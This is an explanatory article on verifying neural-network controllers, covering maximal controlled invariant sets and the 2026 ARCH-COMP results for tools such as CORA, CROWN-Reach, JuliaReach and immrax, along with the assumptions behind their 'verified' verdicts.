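Suppose the controls in the running example could not exceed 0.1 in size. From a state x > 0, the control that pushes hardest toward zero is −0.1, and it leads to 1.1x − 0.1, which is larger than x whenever x > 1. The largest controlled invariant set is then [−1, 1], and no controller could keep the system safe forever from a state between 1 and 1.1.

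*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, August 2026) gives inner and outer approximations of this set for plants modelled by a neural network. The algorithm divides the permitted states into boxes and keeps a box only if a single input provably sends all of it into the remaining boxes. It splits boxes that fail, down to a chosen resolution, and repeats until nothing changes. It needs to test only finitely many inputs, because the bounds on the next state are affine in the input and the test result can change only when a bound crosses the edge of a box.

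For a lane-keeping model with 12 ReLU neurons, the inner approximation took at most 3.8 seconds, even on the finest grid. For a vehicle in a turbulent flow, modelled by a tanh network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the approximation took 80 seconds with 1,024 boxes per side and 34 minutes with 4,096. Both plants have only two state variables. The result holds for the network model, but the analysis does not include the model's error.

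### How such proofs coexist with undecidability

These proofs are consistent with safety over an unlimited horizon being undecidable, because each method may fail to find a set even when one exists. For example, Ye and colleagues' algorithm returns an empty answer both when no controlled invariant set exists and when the grid is too coarse to find one.

Every safe system has a safe invariant set, namely the union of its reachable sets R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on. But this union may have no finite description that a computer could check.

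For some safe loops, no invariant set made of finitely many polytopes can prove safety. If every safe loop with a linear plant and rational coefficients had such a set, also with rational coefficients, a program could confirm the safety of every such loop by listing all candidate sets and checking each exactly. No program can do this, because safety is undecidable for these loops. So for some safe loops, every search of this kind fails, however long it runs.

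## What can current tools verify?

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers run their own tools on shared problems, gives the broadest picture of what closed-loop verification can do. Sasaki and colleagues published the 2026 results for neural network controllers in July. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach ran on 12 tasks, all on the same server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

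A tool reports each task as verified, falsified or unknown, and a falsified verdict requires an actual trajectory that violates the requirement. Because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors, CORA and JuliaReach confirm a violation by enclosing the trajectory in a computed set. CROWN-Reach relies on sampled simulations instead.

### The twelve tasks

| Task | State variables | Controller | Requirement |
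|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | ReLU, 5 layers of 20 | keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | ReLU, 3 layers of 100 | keep all variables within ±2 for 20 s |
| TORA, two other controllers | 4 | 3 layers of 20, one ReLU with tanh output, one sigmoid | reach a goal region within 5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | ReLU, 1 layer of 500 | reach a small goal region within 10 s |
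| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | nine ReLU networks, 5 layers of 20 | stay over 100 feet above or below another aircraft for 10 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | ReLU, 2 layers of 25 | keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 s |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | ReLU, 2 layers of 25 | stay inside a box for 1 s or 0.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU, layers of 100, 100 and 20 | keep sideways position and three angles within ±1 for 2 s |
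| Attitude control | 6 | sigmoid, 3 layers of 64 | avoid an unsafe box for 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | sigmoid, 3 layers of 64 | climb to a set altitude within 5 s and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | tanh, 2 layers of 256 | obey a speed limit that rises with distance, for 40 s |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | ReLU, 2 layers of 64, tanh output | avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s |
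| CartPole | 4 | activation not stated | keep the pole upright and the cart centred from 8 to 10 s |

Seven of the tasks were already in the 2021 competition, and Schilling and colleagues report that all of that year's controllers used ReLU. The smaller TORA controllers came later. Sasaki and colleagues describe both as having sigmoid hidden layers, but label one of them "ReLU/tanh" in their results. According to the JuliaReach documentation page *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*, that controller has ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output.

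### The verdicts

Each number in the next table is the time, in seconds, that the tool took to verify the task. A dash means the competition report gives no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, ReLU with tanh output | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
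| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | falsified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified | falsified | falsified | – |
| Airplane | falsified | falsified | falsified | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
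| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| CartPole | smaller initial set only | unknown | – | – |

Four of the seven tasks from 2021 have at least one falsified verdict, and most of these need interpretation. For example, the "more robust" double pendulum controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but this doesn't show which is better because their requirements differ. The first must keep every variable within ±1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and the second must keep every variable between −1.7 and 2 for one second.

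In VerticalCAS, which the table leaves out, a network advises a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend. The pilot can follow most advisories with one of several accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. The tools instead fixed a rule for the pilot: always take the middle acceleration, or always take the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both rules for four initial rates of descent:

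| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

JuliaReach tested only the middle acceleration and got the same verdicts. The requirement therefore fails for the three faster descents, since the pilot may choose the worst acceleration. For the slowest descent it remains open, because a different acceleration now can lead to a different advisory later, so always moving closer may not be the worst strategy overall. A falsified verdict also does not mean that the aircraft collide, because the task covers only the first 10 seconds of an encounter that starts 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation.

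Apart from that one case, at least one tool verified or falsified the requirement for every task with a pure ReLU controller. No tool did so on the full initial set for two other tasks, spacecraft docking and CartPole.

### TORA: 66 seconds against 0.1

JuliaReach's times on TORA suggest that ReLU networks may be much harder to verify than smooth ones. JuliaReach took 66 seconds on the ReLU controller, with the initial set split into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 pieces, and 0.1 seconds on each of the other two controllers, without splitting.

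Most of the difference comes from the initial sets. The ReLU task starts from a box that is 0.1 wide in each variable, which is split into 240 pieces. Each piece measures about 0.025 × 0.025 × 0.033 × 0.02, slightly larger than the entire initial set of the other tasks, which is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.02. A piece took about 0.27 seconds on average, with five times as many neurons per layer and twice as many control steps as in the other tasks. One of the two fast controllers also has ReLU hidden layers, so the activation function alone cannot explain the gap.

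The other tools don't show the same pattern either. CROWN-Reach was faster on the ReLU task than on the other two, although it also split the initial set into 12 pieces.

### Navigation: the effect of training

The navigation task offers a cleaner comparison because its two controllers differ only in their training. The benefit of set-based training is about as large as described earlier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, using recursive splitting, and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. These results come from a single pair of networks, so they can't be used to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

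### Quadrotor: the size of the initial set

The quadrotor has 12 state variables. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. CORA completed this verification task in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds.

JuliaReach succeeded only when the six uncertain variables started within ±0.004, and that run took 10 seconds. This starting set is 100 times narrower than the original in each of six dimensions, so covering the original with sets of this size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years at the same speed. The tools differ much more in performance on this task than on the shorter and lower-dimensional ones, where they often finish within a few seconds of each other.

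### Spacecraft docking and CartPole

In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The plant is linear and has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's computed set grows so much over the 40 seconds that it would probably violate a linear speed limit too.

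The initial set also leaves almost no margin. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities start within ±0.28. The highest initial speed is 0.396, and the speed limit at the nearest corner, at a distance of 99.0, is 0.403. A computed set that is 2% too large can therefore exceed the limit at the start. JuliaReach verified the task in 7 seconds after its developers halved the velocity range, as JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* also records. Halving the range lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198 and removes the starting states with the least margin.

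CartPole is hard for another reason. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Each step adds some error, so frequent control loosens the bounds, as in the taxiing-aircraft study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues. At the end, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero.

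CORA verified CartPole in 227 seconds after its developers reduced the radius of the initial set to 40% of its original value in each variable. With four variables, this leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's results include an undecided task called "Balancing", which appears to be CartPole.

One earlier tool, GoTube, did report success on the full CartPole task, verifying it in 40 seconds in the 2024 competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). But GoTube is a statistical tool, and "verified" here means with 90% confidence. At the same confidence, it verified the docking speed limit for an initial set with half the original radius. These results suggest that the controllers behave well, but they don't replace a proof that covers every starting state.

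### Progress since 2024

The 2026 competition reused all 12 tasks and the hardware from 2025, so the two years are directly comparable. The verdicts were essentially the same. Four tools took part, down from five, because NNV did not return. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists NNV among the 2025 participants.

The main change was JuliaReach's speed. Its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code.

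| JuliaReach | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 40 min | 14 min |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s |

CORA improved more than CROWN-Reach between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, CORA took 215 seconds on the quadrotor and could not verify the standard navigation controller. CROWN-Reach took 3,465 seconds on the quadrotor in 2024 and 3,466 in 2026.

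### Why the times do not rank the tools

Sasaki and colleagues say that the competition is not meant as a ranking, and several features of the set-up support them.

Immrax analyses continuous feedback instead of sample-and-hold, which reverses the result for the single pendulum. Immrax falsifies the requirement because a trajectory from one corner of the initial set has not reached the permitted range of angles by 0.5 seconds. The other three tools analyse a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, and they verify the requirement. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops. For the same reason, immrax's results on cruise control and TORA, though fast, are not proofs about the sampled controllers. Its result for attitude control is unclear, since the competition report lists it as falsified in the table but verified in the text.

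Developers also tune their tools for each task. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.000000001 for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and its developers chose the number of pieces separately each time. CORA's developers also adjusted their settings for all tasks. The published times exclude the work of finding good settings, so an engineer with a new system will probably need longer. When developers tune their own tools, no tool does worse because a rival configured it badly, so Kochdumper and colleagues compared CORA only with times published by each tool's own developers.

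Differences in programming language also affect the times. CROWN-Reach and immrax can run on graphics processors, but the server's specification lists none.

The tasks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers per network, and at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs per controller. Verifiers that check a network on its own can handle some much larger networks. The participants chose the tasks by consensus, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may favour some tools. They call for larger networks, more complex plants and harder requirements in future editions.

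Different tools may have verified different loops under the same task name. In 2024, CROWN-Reach's developers noted that the sigmoid TORA controller they analysed computes its control input as 22(y − 0.5), where y is the network's output, although the task description says 11y. JuliaReach's documentation also gives 11y. If y comes from a sigmoid and lies between 0 and 1, the first formula can give positive or negative inputs, but the second can't give negative ones. The requirements are currently in plain text files, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single machine-readable format that would also specify how the controller and plant connect.

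### What a "verified" verdict assumes

A "verified" result is a proof about a mathematical model of the system. Whether it also holds for the physical machine depends on assumptions that the tools do not check.

**A proof assumes that the plant model is correct.** The competition's models are deliberately simple. The single pendulum has no friction and a gravitational constant of 1, the airplane's equations treat aerodynamic forces as part of the control input, and the docking equations are a first-order approximation of orbital motion. A proof does not cover forces that the model leaves out. Discretisation can also introduce an error that the proof does not bound, as in Xie and Alanwar's discrete-time proofs. They estimate that this error is proportional to the fifth power of the time step and far smaller than the errors they do bound.

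**Disturbances stay within known limits.** Kochdumper and colleagues define the reachable set for disturbances that remain in a given set at all times. If a single gust of wind is stronger than the set allows, the guarantee no longer applies. Among the competition's plants, only the unicycle has a disturbance term, an unknown acceleration of at most 0.0001. This alone could change the speed by at most 0.001 over the 10 seconds.

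Verification results also depend on the form of the disturbance. JuliaReach represents the disturbance as an extra state variable with an uncertain initial value. Its developers keep that value constant during the run, so their result does not cover disturbances that vary over time. Varying disturbances can be worse than constant ones. In a cart-pole experiment by Wang and colleagues, errors timed to the loop's resonance caused far larger deviations than random errors.

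In every competition task, the network receives the plant's actual state, or values computed directly from it. Schilling and colleagues also assume that the network computes the control instantly. A physical controller acts on slightly wrong and slightly old information because sensors are noisy and computation takes time. Some methods can include bounded sensor errors, but the competition does not test this. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat uncertainty about the state as a verification problem of its own in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

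**Rounding errors can invalidate a safety proof.** Computers round most numbers, which can move a computed bound inwards. Suppose the true maximum of a state x is 1.5 and the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.5. A tool that rounds its upper limit down to 1.4999999 would certify an unsafe system. *Interval arithmetic* prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. JuliaReach uses it for the plant, according to Sasaki and colleagues. A fully rigorous proof must also account for rounding in the network analysis and in any optimisation solver the tool calls.

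Programming errors can also invalidate a proof. Xie and Alanwar tested for them by simulating many trajectories, including some that start at the corners of the initial set, and checking at every step that the computed set contained the simulated states. They found no violations. This test can expose a serious mistake, but it could miss an error that omits only a sliver at the edge of a set, because random trajectories rarely land there.
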